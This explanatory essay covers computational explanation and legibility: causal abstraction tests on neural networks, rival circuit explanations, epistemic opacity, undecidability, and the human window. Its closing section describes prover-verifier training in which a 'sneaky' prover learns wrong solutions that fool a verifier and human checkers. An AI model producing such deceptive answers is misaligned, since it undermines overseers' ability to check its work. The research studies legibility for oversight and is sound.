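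Critics say that definitions like his still allow too much. Shagrir (2012), in *Computation, implementation, cognition*, argues that under these definitions the laws of nature could still allow one system to implement several complex automata at once. Chalmers had already accepted this, and compared it to a computer running two programs. In his view, it would be a problem only if every system implemented everything. Bishop, in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, defends a narrower version of Putnam's claim, in which any open system can be matched to the steps an automaton takes on one particular input. He thinks this is enough to discredit computational theories of conscious experience. Bishop's claim matters less to someone trying to understand a machine because, as Creel argued, a trace of one run doesn't explain how the steps work together.

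Chalmers also worried that his definition might exclude too much. Many computers use virtual memory, which can move a stored value from place to place, so the value has no region of its own. He left open how far the requirement could be loosened. The question is pressing for neural networks because training usually spreads a value over many units that also carry other values.

### Changing a value and checking the answer

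Causal abstraction is a mathematical theory that turns Chalmers's requirement into a test people can run. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, use it to define implementation. They treat both the machine, L, and the high-level account, H, as sets of variables with rules for calculating each variable from others. An intervention *i* on the machine overrides some of these rules, for example by fixing a variable at a chosen value. One translation, τ, turns states of the machine into states of the account, and another, ω, turns interventions on the machine into interventions on the account. H is an abstraction of L if, for every intervention that ω covers,

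τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i))

A researcher changes the machine, runs it and translates the result into the terms of the description. The researcher also makes the matching change in the description and runs that. The two results must agree for the description to be true of the machine.

In practice, researchers usually run the system on two inputs and copy an internal value from one run into the other, a method called an interchange intervention. *Causal Abstraction* (2023), a long treatment of the theory, measures how close a description is to being true by the share of these swaps in which the system behaves as the description predicts.

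*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) introduces the method with a network that adds three numbers, x, y and z. The hypothesis is that the network first adds x and y to get a subtotal, S, and then adds z. The following network is small enough to test by hand and has two units, h₁ and h₂, between its inputs and its output.

h₁ = x + y + 3z

h₂ = x + y − z

output = (h₁ + h₂) / 2

The network always outputs x + y + z. To test whether it uses the intermediate sum S = x + y, researchers can run it on 1, 2, 3, where S is 3, and on 4, 5, 6, where S is 9. If it does, replacing the S in the first run with the S from the second should change the first run's output to 9 + 3 = 12.

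| Run | h₁ | h₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs 1, 2, 3 | 12 | 0 | 6 |
| Inputs 4, 5, 6 | 27 | 3 | 15 |
| Inputs 1, 2, 3, with h₁ from the other run | 27 | 0 | 13.5 |
| Inputs 1, 2, 3, with h₂ from the other run | 12 | 3 | 7.5 |
| Inputs 1, 2, 3, with S from the other run | 18 | 6 | 12 |

Copying either unit alone gives the wrong answer, so neither holds S by itself, but the two together do, since S = (h₁ + 3h₂) / 4 and z = (h₁ − h₂) / 4. To change S to 9 and leave z at 3, the tester sets h₁ to 9 + 9 = 18 and h₂ to 9 − 3 = 6, and the output is 12, as the hypothesis predicts. This works for any inputs because S + 3z and S − z always average to S + z. The hypothesis is therefore true of this network, although S and z are stored across the same two units.

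A rival hypothesis is that the network first adds y and z. The inputs (1, 2, 3) and (2, 1, 3) both produce h₁ = 12 and h₂ = 0, but y + z is 5 in the first case and 4 in the second. The sum therefore can't be recovered from the two units, so the hypothesis fails under any translation.

Trained networks rarely match a single readable description exactly. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) starts from the premise that such a description may be only partly true of a network. It examined GPT-2 small, an early language model, after training it to add three numbers from 1 to 10. At each layer, it compared five hypotheses: that the network had added nothing yet, that it had added a particular pair (one hypothesis for each of the three pairs), or that it had added all three numbers.

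The swap test is stronger than the reading technique that Hupkes and colleagues used on nested sums. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* points out that people can often read a value from a network's units even though the value has no effect on the output.

### Any algorithm in any network

In the worked example, S and z redescribe h₁ and h₂ without losing anything. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) explains that an account of the original system carries over to a system redescribed in this way. This redescription is linear, meaning that it only multiplies the values by fixed numbers and adds them up. The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require that, and Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved what happens when any lossless redescription will do. Every algorithm that gives the same answers as the network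 then counts as an abstraction of it, under five conditions:

- The possible inputs can be numbered off in a list, as all finite texts can.
- Each layer keeps enough information to tell every input from every other.
- In each layer, some setting of the units leads to each possible output.
- The network is large enough, and has enough layers, for the algorithm to fit.
- The network solves the task.

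The result closely resembles Putnam's claim about automata with inputs, that a system with the right outputs implements every automaton with those outputs. The requirement that each layer keep enough information serves the same purpose as the lazy machine's record of its inputs. If a layer's state identifies the input, a complicated enough translation can look up whatever value the algorithm would have at that point. The rival hypothesis could fail for the small adding network because that network doesn't meet this requirement. Large language models probably nearly meet it.

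A proof that such translations exist doesn't show that anyone could find them, so Sutter and colleagues trained some. One task was to judge whether two pairs of items had the same relation, meaning that the items matched in both pairs or in neither. With linear translations, the fit between a small network and two sensible algorithms dropped sharply in the third layer, which seemed to show where in the network the computation happens. With more flexible translations, the fit was nearly perfect in every layer. The flexible translations even reached over 80% accuracy on a network with random weights, which had not learned the task.

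Sutter and colleagues also tested language models with 31 million to 410 million weights. In a typical sentence, Juana and Kristi find a mango, and Kristi gives it to someone. The model should continue with "Juana". The algorithm for this task has one internal value, which records the order of the names. Flexible translations matched the algorithm to untrained models of every size with 100% accuracy, although the two smallest models couldn't do the task even after training.

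In these cases the algorithm can't have come from the network, so the trained translation must have supplied it. But one algorithm for the matching task stayed at about 50% accuracy even with flexible translations, probably because the translations were still too simple. The translations also failed when the sentences in the final test used names that hadn't appeared during training. Linear translations became accurate at roughly the same time as the model learned the task, though they were sometimes more accurate than the model.

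### One small network, 45,702 explanations

Using only simple translations doesn't avoid the problem shown by the theorems about unlimited ones. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, found many rival explanations without complicated translations. They trained a network with two layers of three hidden units to compute XOR, which can be done in several ways. One is to check that at least one input is true and that they aren't both true. Another is to check for "the first but not the second" and "the second but not the first", and accept either.

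The network is so small that they could search it exhaustively in two ways. They first looked for circuits, meaning parts of the network that still compute XOR perfectly when the rest is removed, and found 85. They then looked for logic gates that fitted the activity of each circuit's units, and found an average of about 536 complete interpretations per circuit, or 45,543 in all. For the second search, they started with two algorithms for XOR and looked for places in the network where swapping values had exactly the predicted effects. They found 159 such places, with matches for both algorithms.

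The larger total of 45,543 interpretations is less worrying because those interpretations describe circuits running alone, which is weaker evidence about the whole network than a swap test. Méloux and colleagues also count two explanations as incompatible if they assign the same algorithm to different units, so the totals overstate the number of different ways of computing XOR. But they tried only two of the 56 algorithms they listed, and both passed the strictest test perfectly.

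As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the circuit search and from 8 to 3,700 for the algorithm search. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one match in the algorithm search, and none had exactly one interpretation in the circuit search. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the numbers, but only up to four gates. Choosing the simplest explanation didn't resolve the ambiguity either, and Méloux and colleagues ask whether one extra unit is enough reason to reject a completely different account.

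They also question whether an explanation needs to be unique. Physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics that assume different underlying quantities but make the same predictions. Several accurate explanations of a network may likewise be equally useful for predicting or controlling it. This is a fair reply if the explanations agree on every case anyone cares about, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know which algorithm the network uses, because the tests support two answers.

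Uniqueness is also hard to establish by experiment. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) explains that one example shows that some circuit of a given size can do a task, but showing that no smaller circuit can do it requires ruling out every smaller one.

Work from 2026 suggests that the problem extends from toy networks to language models. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that circuits with little overlap can reproduce the same behaviour, because a large network contains so many possible circuits that some will produce nearly identical results. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) found multiple circuits in models with up to 1.4 billion weights. Its title suggests, reassuringly, that they are different ways to carry out one computation. But *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied the analysis in defensible ways and found circuits that were not functionally interchangeable.

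*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of selected groups of neurons in three families of language models. Alternative circuits were common when a model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high. Two methods of disabling neurons, setting them to zero and giving them values from another input, led to opposite conclusions about the same neurons.

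### Which translations should count?

Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem. They agree that, in a minimal sense, a network implements every algorithm that some translation maps onto it, because the translation gives real control over the network. But they argue that not every such algorithm explains the network, since a good explanation should let us predict what the network will do with inputs nobody has tried.

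One example from Geiger and colleagues is a circuit that checks whether two pairs of items either both match or both differ. One part records whether the first pair matches, but this record has no effect on the output. Another part computes the whole answer in one step from all four items, and the output copies it. Under a suitable translation, the circuit still implements an algorithm that checks each pair separately and then compares the results. But to "change" the result for the first pair under this translation, a researcher has to replace the rule that computes the whole answer. Geiger and colleagues suspect that an account based on such artificial changes would be a poor guide to the circuit's behavior on new inputs.

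The failure on unfamiliar names supports this view. Geiger and colleagues also cite work by Jing Huang and others, who used linear translations to find values inside language models and could then predict how the models would handle unfamiliar versions of a task. For example, a model that had judged whether a price lay between two numbers might then be given the price in Turkish lira. Testing on new inputs isn't a complete safeguard, because flexible translations in the 2025 experiments did work on new inputs that resembled the training examples.

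The most common precaution is to allow only linear translations. Geiger and colleagues wrote in 2025 that nobody had found a large pretrained language model that stores a value in a form only a non-linear translation could extract, though small recurrent networks do this. Sutter and colleagues recommend this limit when there is reason to think the network stores the relevant information linearly. Otherwise, they see no principled way to choose between a simple translation and an accurate one.

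Even a linear translation can make a model appear to use information that it ignores. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) imagine a language model that correctly matches verbs to singular and plural subjects. They add one unit that records whether the subject is a man or a woman and connects to nothing, so the model's behaviour doesn't change. A linear translation can combine this idle unit with the part of the model that controls the verb into a single value. Copying that value from a sentence about a woman into one about a man then changes "is" to "are". A researcher would wrongly conclude that the model uses plural verbs for women.

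The researchers trained a linear translation that produced this absurd effect in a real language model with about a billion weights. They then tested a more believable hypothesis, that Llama 3.1 8B, a larger model, adds two-digit numbers by recording whether there is a 1 to carry. There is a carry in 27 + 64 = 91 but not in 18 + 11 = 29, so copying "no carry" from the second sum into the first should change 91 to 81. A linear translation produced such changes reliably. But when the researchers removed the part of the model's state that the translation used, the model still got 98.8% of sums right, compared with 99.1% before, so it hardly seems to need that part for addition.

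They also found a geometric warning sign. In the false cases, the difference that separated the inputs was at right angles to the change that altered the output. In a genuine case, where the model matched verbs to singular and plural subjects, that difference also pushed the output towards the right answer. The removal test is strong evidence but not proof, because language models can sometimes compensate when a part is removed.

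## Limits that remain when everything can be read

A reader may have the full text of a program, an accurate description of how it works and a recording of every run, and still be unable to answer some questions about it. The calculation may be too long for anyone to follow, or nobody may know how to predict its outcome.

### Too long to follow

Most of the debate starts from two definitions in Paul Humphreys's *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (2009). Humphreys calls a process opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all of its "epistemically relevant elements", which are roughly the steps that bear on whether its result is justified. The process is essentially opaque to that person if their nature makes it impossible for them to know all of these elements. Bookbinding is opaque to most people who read books, but they could learn it in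 a few lessons. Humphreys thinks lessons would not help with a large computer simulation, because its calculations are "so fast and so complex" that no person or group can reproduce or understand them in practice.

Creel objects that speed isn't the problem. Even the simplest sum on a modern computer happens too fast to watch, yet a programmer can understand it afterwards by reading the code and the logs. The obstacle is the size and complexity of the calculation. *Opacity thought through* (Beisbart 2021) uses the example of HadCM3, a British climate model. HadCM3 can simulate 400 years of climate in about seven million half-hour steps, each of which updates the atmosphere at over 130,000 points. Someone checking one of these updates every second, day and night, would need about 30,000 years, however slowly the computer ran.

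Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, revise Humphreys's definition of opacity. They treat a computation as a long argument for its result. It is opaque to a person who does not have access to all the steps of the argument and cannot survey them, meaning check them in the time and with the mental capacity that person has. A person lacks access if the computer overwrites its intermediate values before anyone can see them, and may be unable to survey the steps even when every value is saved. What counts as a step depends on the reader. Someone who understands the two gates that add the rightmost column of the shopkeeper's sum can treat that column as a single step. Someone who knows the whole processor could justify every step of a short machine-code program that prints a greeting.

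Beisbart finds this too narrow. Programmers have long known that they can't check a simulation by hand, so they test it on problems with known answers. Beisbart imagines a super-scientist, Susan, who has checked every calculation in a simulation but still does not understand why it produced its result. She may know that a variable was above 0.8 at one step and above 1 at the next, without grasping that the earlier value is part of the reason for the later one. She may also be unable to say what would have happened if one of the calculations had gone wrong.

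Mathematicians were in a similar position after OpenAI announced in September 2026 that its AI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about whether the standard equations of fluid flow can break down. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reports that mathematicians believe the 166-page proof is correct but have learned very little from it. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University thought the proof could help the field after "some serious re-writing".

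Beisbart defines a method as opaque to the extent that average scientists who have set it up and run it once find it difficult to know and understand why its results arise. One HadCM3 forecast put the rise in sea level between 1990 and 2100 at 0.44 metres. To understand that number, scientists would need to be able to say how it would change if, for instance, the model treated clouds differently. They can change the model and rerun it, but this is slow. A low-resolution version took about four hours per simulated month on one processor that researchers timed, so repeating the forecast once at that speed would take about 220 days.

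Under this definition, opacity is a matter of degree, as it is in San Pedro's *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity* (2020). The definition suits people who have to repair or extend a model, while Durán and Formanek's definition is enough for people who only need to know whether the answer is right.

### No method works for every program

A reader with enough time and memory could check every step of HadCM3. But in *Explaining Epistemic Opacity*, Alvarado (2021) argues that some opacity in computing does not come from human limits. Mathematics has an example of a limit that applies to computers as much as to people.

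The halting problem is to find a method that can tell, for any program and any input, whether the program will eventually stop. The standard proof that no such method exists goes back to a 1936 paper by Turing. Suppose somebody has written a program H that always finishes and always gives the right answer. A programmer could then use H to build another program, D, which takes the text of any program p and does the following:

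1. Use H to find out whether p would stop if its input were its own text.
2. If H's answer is "it stops", loop forever.
3. If H's answer is "it never stops", stop at once.

When D runs on its own text, it loops forever if H's answer is "it stops" and stops if H's answer is "it never stops". H is wrong either way, so no such program can exist.

In 1953 the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice extended this result to almost every question about what programs do. His theorem covers any property that some programs have and others lack, provided it depends only on which output, if any, a program gives for each input. Adding two numbers correctly is one such property.

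No checking program can tell, for every program, whether it adds correctly. Suppose one could. To find out whether a program p stops on an input x, a programmer could write a new program, Q, that takes two numbers, runs p on x, ignores the result, and then outputs the sum of the two numbers. Q adds correctly exactly when p stops on x, because otherwise it never reaches the addition. The checker's answer about Q would therefore solve the halting problem, which no program can do.

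The same argument works for other properties if Q ends by running a program that has the property. This works only if programs that never give an output lack the property. If they have it, the argument applies to the opposite property, since a checker for one is also a checker for the other.

Rice's theorem rules out a method that handles every program, always finishes and is never wrong. Giving up any one of these demands makes a method possible. For example, programmers use checking tools that sometimes report "possible error" when there is none, and some programming languages allow only programs that are certain to stop. The theorem does not cover questions about a program's text, such as how many lines it has, or about what it does in its first thousand steps.

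The theorem also doesn't prevent anyone from proving something about a particular program, as seL4's developers did for their kernel. But a related result limits such proofs. Suppose a fixed set of sound axioms could prove, for every program that never stops, that it never stops. Someone could then determine whether any program stops by running it while searching through all possible proofs, because either the program would stop or the search would find a proof that it never does. That would solve the halting problem, which is impossible. So for any fixed set of sound axioms, some program runs forever but the axioms can't prove that it does, though a stronger set may.

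The theorem is about ideal machines with unlimited memory. A real computer has a finite number of states, so if it runs long enough without outside input, it must return to an earlier state and then repeat itself forever. An observer could therefore find out whether a program stops by waiting until it either stops or repeats a state. With 64 kilobytes of memory, however, the number of steps before that happens could have over 157,000 digits.

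### The Collatz program

A program can be easy to read even though nobody knows everything it will do. This one starts from any whole number n above zero:

1. If n is 1, stop.
2. If n is even, replace it with n/2.
3. If n is odd, replace it with 3n + 1.
4. Go back to line 1.

Starting from 5, the program goes through 16, 8, 4 and 2 before it reaches 1. Starting from 27, it takes 111 steps and climbs as high as 9,232. The Collatz conjecture is that the program stops for every starting number. Computers have confirmed this up to about 2.4 × 10²¹, but no number of successful runs can prove it.

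There is good reason to expect the conjecture to be true. An odd number always leads to an even one, which can be halved twice on average before it becomes odd again. A typical round therefore multiplies the number by about 3 and divides it by 4, so numbers tend to shrink. This explains typical behaviour but does not rule out a rare number that climbs forever or gets caught in a loop.

The Collatz conjecture was still unresolved in the autumn of 2026, even though AI had solved several famous problems. *Collatz's Fiendish Conjecture* (Evans, 2026), a newspaper column from late November, still used it as an example of a problem that is easy to state and hard to prove. ProofAtlas, a website where AI agents collaborate on mathematics, also lists it as open, alongside a partial result from September. Lech Mazur's manuscript, with a computer-checked proof, shows that at least a fixed share of all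 starting numbers reach 1 within 10.46 × ln(n) steps, where ln is the natural logarithm. Earlier counts had left open the possibility that the share of numbers reaching 1 shrinks toward zero as numbers get larger. The new result still leaves out many numbers, including 27, which takes more than the 34 steps the limit would allow.

In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" produced with AI assistance and written for Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs. According to the developers' account, quoted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, it was invalid because it exploited a bug in Lean's core. Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of a plain falsehood, and the developers had a fix within an hour of his report.

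Rice's theorem leaves open the possibility of proving the conjecture. In 1972 the mathematician John Conway proved that no general method can settle all problems of a similar form, but the original problem could still have its own proof. People have settled large collections of small programs one by one. In 2024 an online group, the Busy Beaver Challenge, proved that a Turing machine with five states and two symbols, starting on a blank tape, can run for at most 47,176,870 steps if it ever stops. There are almost 17 trillion such machines, and the group had to show that every one still running after that point would run forever. General-purpose programs settled nearly all of these cases, but a handful needed individual proofs.

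### Processes without shortcuts

A program that adds the whole numbers from 1 to a million takes a million steps, but the formula n(n + 1)/2 gives the answer, 500,000,500,000, almost at once. Stephen Wolfram, a physicist and software developer, calls a process computationally irreducible if no such shortcut can give its result with much less work than running it.

His favourite candidate is Rule 30, which starts with one black square in a row of white ones. The colour of each new square depends on the square directly above it and that square's left and right neighbours. If the left neighbour is white, the new square is black when at least one of the other two is black. If the left neighbour is black, the new square is black only when the other two are both white. With 1 for black and 0 for white, the first four rows are 1, 111, 11001 and 1101111. The middle column therefore begins 1, 1, 0,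 1, and it passes standard tests of randomness, though the left side of the pattern settles into regular stripes. *Rule 30*, an undated page from the amateur project Wolfram · Collatz · Mahler, reports that nobody can yet prove whether the middle column ever repeats.

Anyone can explain the colour of a square in Rule 30 by pointing to the three squares above it. But no one knows a much better way to find the colour of the middle square in the billionth row than to work out the rows before it. The philosopher Mark Bedau thinks many complex systems in nature are like this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer Simulations in Science* (2013), he argues that scientists can predict such systems only by simulating them step by step, which he calls having to "crawl the causal web".

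The best evidence for irreducibility is a proof about programs in general. It concerns whether a program stops within a set number of steps, such as a million, which can always be settled by running the program for that many steps. Suppose a general method always found the answer in far fewer steps. A programmer could then build a program like D that applies this method to its own code and does the opposite of what the method predicts. If the method predicted that the program wouldn't stop in time, the program would stop at once, well within the limit, and the prediction would be wrong. No general method can therefore be much faster than running the programs.

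Like Rice's theorem, this applies to methods that must work for all programs and does not show that any particular process lacks a shortcut. The evidence that Rule 30 lacks one is that its middle column looks random and that about 40 years of study have not produced a shortcut. This evidence is fairly weak, because the digits of pi look random too, and for centuries people assumed they had to calculate the earlier digits to reach a later one. In 1995 mathematicians found a formula that gives any digit of pi in base 16 without the ones before it. The evidence is stronger for Rule 110, a similar rule that Matthew Cook proved can carry out any computation, so a drastic shortcut that worked for it from every starting row would also be a drastic shortcut for every program.

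Cryptography can also make a program's workings hard to recover on purpose, even for someone who has its complete text.

### Living with opacity

Philosophers disagree about what people should do when they can't follow a computation. Humphreys wrote in 2004 that scientists must "abandon the insistence on epistemic transparency for computational science" and improve their models by trial and error. He also distrusts arguments about what is possible in principle. A weather model that took a million years to run would be useless for forecasting, and he calls the idea of a computer that calculates everything instantly a fantasy. His warning is fair for anyone who has to use a result, but what is possible in principle still matters because it separates obstacles that better tools might remove from those they can't, such as the halting problem.

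Creel thinks it is too early to give up on transparency. At the Large Hadron Collider, computers keep about 100 of every 600 million particle collisions and discard the rest. Some physicists called a proposal to let neural networks make the choice "a nightmare". A good track record would be less reassuring than usual, because most of the evidence of mistakes would be in the discarded collisions. Where full transparency is impossible, she would settle for whichever of her three kinds the task needs.

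Durán and Formanek accept that most simulations are opaque but deny that this makes their results untrustworthy. In their view, scientists are justified in believing a result if it comes from a process that usually gives true results, even if nobody can survey the process. They list four sources of evidence that a simulation is reliable:

- tests of whether it solves its equations correctly and matches observations
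- checks on whether its results survive changes in its assumptions
- the past successes and failures of similar simulations
- expert knowledge

They also answer Julian Newman, who argues that software is opaque only when it is poorly engineered. They point out that good engineering depends on hiding details from programmers.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several objections to trusting a system only because it is reliable. The sources of evidence for its reliability must be reliable too, and Durán and Formanek do not explain where this chain ends. John Symons and Jack Horner argue that scientists can't estimate a program's errors from a sample of tests, as they can for ordinary measurements, because each branch in the code can lead to different behaviour. A program with 100 independent two-way branches has about 10³⁰ possible paths, and testing a billion of them every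 second would take about 40 trillion years. Alvarado adds that judging a device's reliability requires knowing how it fails, which means looking inside it.

The Lean bug is evidence for both sides. Mathematicians trust Lean partly because other programs can check the same proofs, and one of these, nanoda, did not have the bug, according to Lean's release note (2026). But Kumar had found a different bug in nanoda, and showed that a single false proof could exploit both. Outside evidence that a checker is reliable is useful but can fail, and only people who understood Lean's internals could find the cause of the Lean bug and fix it. Reliability is most convincing where mistakes soon come to light, as with daily weather forecasts, and much less so for a forecast of the sea level in 2100, which nobody can check until then.

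In *The Fallacy of Inscrutability* (2018), the computer scientist Joshua Kroll argues that no system is bound to be inscrutable, because people choose to build each one for a purpose and decide that it is good enough to use. Others can demand to know their reasons, and can also study the system's inputs, outputs and effects. A lending program might learn, for example, that well-dressed applicants tend to repay their loans. Nice clothes do not make anyone creditworthy, so a reviewer should reject the program, and can do so without an explanation of any individual decision.

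Kroll accepts that mathematics makes some programs difficult or impossible to examine, but he argues that designers can avoid these limits. For example, if a programmer adds a counter that halts the Collatz program after a million steps, anyone can see that it will always stop. However, the counter may halt it on a number that would have reached 1 later.

This is a good argument for demanding more from the people who build systems, but a weaker one for the claim that "no system is wholly inscrutable". Knowing that a chess program is meant to win does not explain why it lost its queen. Kroll also admits that people often create a barrier to understanding by applying learning techniques to data without considering what the results should capture. He calls this barrier illusory because the people in charge chose it, and he calls the use of inadequate technology malpractice. That makes clear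 who is to blame, but someone who has to work with the finished system still can't understand it.

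## How legibility should be defined

Anyone who wants to demand legible systems, or pay extra for them, has to say what would count as one. People have proposed several definitions, and four very different systems are enough to test them:

- a table that lists the best move for every position in a chess ending, about four million in all
- the Collatz program, which takes up four lines but whose behaviour nobody can fully predict
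- a million lines of good code, divided into 10,000 modules of about 100 lines, each with one stated job
- a neural network whose answers only another program can explain

### Michie's human window

The chess table is real. At a conference in Toronto in 1977, Ken Thompson, who later described the compiler attack, showed a program that used it. The program played the ending of king and queen against king and rook, which the side with the queen should win from almost every position. *The Creative Computer* (Michie and Johnston, 1984) explains that Thompson had no complete set of rules for this ending. He used a computer to work backwards through every position and store the best move for each. The program played the rook's side by looking up the move that delayed defeat longest.

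Two International Masters played the side with the queen: Hans Berliner, a former world correspondence champion, and Lawrence Day, the Canadian champion. Every position they faced was winning, but they could not win in many attempts. Players of this ending learn never to separate the king from the rook, because the rook needs the king's protection. The program separated them repeatedly but always narrowly survived. Berliner and Day wanted to know the strategy behind these moves, but the only answer was that they were in the table.

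A program that calculates its moves has the opposite problem. It can print every line of play it examined, but that may be 100 million positions, which nobody could digest. Michie and Johnston compare this with the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where 100 to 200 alarms went off in the first few minutes and the excess information led the operators to make more mistakes. The human window lies between these extremes. Programs inside it need no more memory or calculation than a person can manage, which Michie and Johnston put at about seven items in short-term memory and 18 mental decisions a second, give or take half.

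Van Emden and Vellino's *From Chinese Room to Human Window* makes the idea more exact by separating what people can understand from what they can carry out. If Thompson's table were printed like a telephone directory, anyone could find the right move in it without knowing why it was right. A program that contains only the rules of chess and searches every line of play to the end is easy to understand and check, but nobody could carry it out, because most positions are many moves from the end of the game.

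Other programs for the same ending lie between these two. Some use rules that match types of position with moves. Others divide the ending into smaller goals, such as driving the enemy king to the edge of the board, and search only far enough to reach the next goal. People can both understand and carry out such programs if they recognise the types of position, and this overlap is called the human window.

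Michie and Johnston accept that staying inside the window reduces performance, but they think it is worthwhile because machines keep getting cheaper and people don't. Van Emden and Vellino argue that staying inside it may even save money. One rule can replace many table entries, and a little stored knowledge can save a lot of searching, so the cheapest computer able to play the ending perfectly would run a program from the middle of the range. But this would be true only if extremely weak computers were on the market, since the cheapest real ones can store the whole table.

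Michie's practical concern was supervision. In 1975 the Dutch steel company Hoogovens installed a highly automated mill for rolling hot slabs into thin sheet. Each set of rollers has to run faster than the one before it, and a wrong speed can cause an expensive stoppage. A computer set the speeds from accurate mathematical models, and human operators could override it. Van Emden and Vellino report that the operators couldn't understand what the line did under computer control. They were tempted to step in when the computer was right, so they learned to stand back, and then they failed to step in when something was going wrong. According to Michie and Johnston, the operators could not see the steel, because the new design enclosed it, and they sometimes left their control posts empty. Productivity fell below that of mills with traditional controls.

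The engineers who chose the models presumably understood them, but the operators needed to judge, while the steel was moving, whether the computer was making a mistake. The human window doesn't capture this difference because it leaves out the reader's job and the time available.

Requiring that a person be able to carry out the program by hand also gives odd results for two of the test systems. A million lines of code don't meet this requirement, although a programmer might find and repair a fault in one module in an afternoon. The Collatz program does meet it, at least for small starting numbers, but nobody yet knows whether the program stops for every starting number.

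### Simulatable and decomposable systems

In 2016, many researchers were calling their machine-learning models interpretable without defining the term. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) distinguishes several meanings of it. A model is simulatable if a person can use its input and parameters to work through every calculation that leads to its output in a reasonable time. It is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation.

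Simulatability can refer to the size of the model or to the work behind one answer. A decision tree, a branching series of yes-or-no questions, may have over a million end points if it is 20 questions deep, but a person can reach any of them by answering 20 questions. Lipton concluded that no type of model is interpretable by nature, because a very long list of rules or a very deep tree can be less transparent than a compact neural network. He also admitted that "reasonable" is subjective, though he thought that, given the limits of human thinking, people could disagree by only a few orders of magnitude.

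Creel's objection to relying on traces also applies to simulatability. In many programs, the easiest path to follow is the one that immediately produces an error message, and being able to follow that path would hardly make the system transparent.

Decomposability has a different weakness, since the explanation of one part can depend on the others. In Lipton's example, a formula that predicts the risk of flu may give vaccination a positive or negative weight, depending on whether it also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity. Creel adds that Lipton doesn't specify what kind of explanation is good enough.

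The chess table is decomposable because each entry has an obvious explanation, which is that the program plays this move in this position. It is also simulatable in the sense that finding a single answer takes one look-up. Knowing this would not have helped Berliner and Day. Decomposability works better for the million lines of code, where a programmer can explain each module in terms of its job.

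Researchers have tried to turn both ideas into tests. In a survey described in *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020), people picked a formula's output from several options and answered questions about how it behaves as one variable changes. The score was the share of correct answers, but neither test had a standard procedure. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still uses Lipton's categories and still calls interpretability an "ill-defined concept".

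### Short descriptions

A legible system could also be defined as one that has a short complete description. Mathematicians measure this with Kolmogorov complexity, which Andrey Kolmogorov proposed in the 1960s. The complexity K(x) of a text x is the length of the shortest program that prints x.

The chess table is very simple by this measure. It would take up about four million bytes even at one byte per entry, but a short program that contains the rules of chess and works backwards through the positions could print all of it. Van Emden and Vellino estimate that a program containing only the rules and searching every line of play would take around 10,000 bytes. The shortest description of the table is therefore something people can read and check, but it would not have helped the two masters, because they had no time to carry it out. The Collatz program is shorter still, but its text doesn't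 show whether it always stops.

Description length also has a theoretical problem, because no program can calculate K for every text. If one could, a programmer could use it in a second program that goes through all texts in order and prints the first whose complexity is above some limit. If the limit is high enough, the second program will be shorter than the limit. It would then be a description shorter than the text's complexity, which is a contradiction.

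The shortest account of an answer may leave out everything a reader needs. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito, 2026) gives the example of a model whose entire stated reasoning is "the answer is 5", which is extremely short and repeats nothing but contains no actual reasoning. By contrast, the full description of the million lines of code is very long, but a reader usually needs only a small part of it at a time.

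### Measuring how well people check answers

Researchers can measure legibility by giving people a system's output and recording how quickly and accurately they judge it. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) did this at OpenAI in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, where they count an answer as legible if its reasoning is clear and easy to check.

Researchers trained a language model on school mathematics problems, rewarding it only for correct answers. Its solutions grew longer because it solved each problem in several ways, and later became largely unintelligible, though the answers were still correct. Human contractors had 45 seconds to judge whether each solution was right. They reliably judged solutions from before the training, but were slower and less accurate with later ones.

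Kirchner and colleagues then tried a different method, training two models in rounds. A much smaller model, the verifier, learned to predict whether a solution was correct. The large model, the prover, wrote solutions in two roles. In both, it earned rewards when the verifier rated its solution as correct, but the solution had to be correct in the helpful role and wrong in the sneaky role. In the next round, a new verifier also trained on these solutions, so the prover had to make subtler mistakes to get wrong solutions rated as correct.

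Ideally, every helpful solution is correct and the verifier accepts it, while rejecting every wrong solution that a similar prover could produce. The experiment only partly approached this ideal, but its effects carried over to people. As training went on, contractors judged the helpful solutions faster and more accurately. Eventually these solutions were as legible as those from before training, and the model's answers were correct much more often than at the start. Contractors also found the sneaky solutions harder to catch, though that result came from a pilot study with design flaws.

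The method made the model less accurate, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax. The model was right about 60% of the time, compared with 80% for the model trained only to be correct. The experiment used just one set of fairly easy problems with known answers, and the method did not work well when the verifier was too small or as large as the prover.

*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) tries to avoid the tax by using one model to solve the problem and another, the translator, to rewrite the solution in a form that a small verifier can check. In their test, 57.0% of the solver's solutions and 56.9% of the translated ones were correct, compared with 22.3% for a model trained in a way similar to the 2024 method. The translator's solutions became shorter and more structured, but Kim and Lee did not test whether people found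 them easier to check.

Here only another machine can explain the answer. The translated solution may help a reader decide whether the answer is right, but training rewarded the translator for keeping the answer and convincing the verifier, not for describing how the solver worked. Kirchner and colleagues draw the same distinction, and think that correctness matters more than understanding in high-stakes settings.

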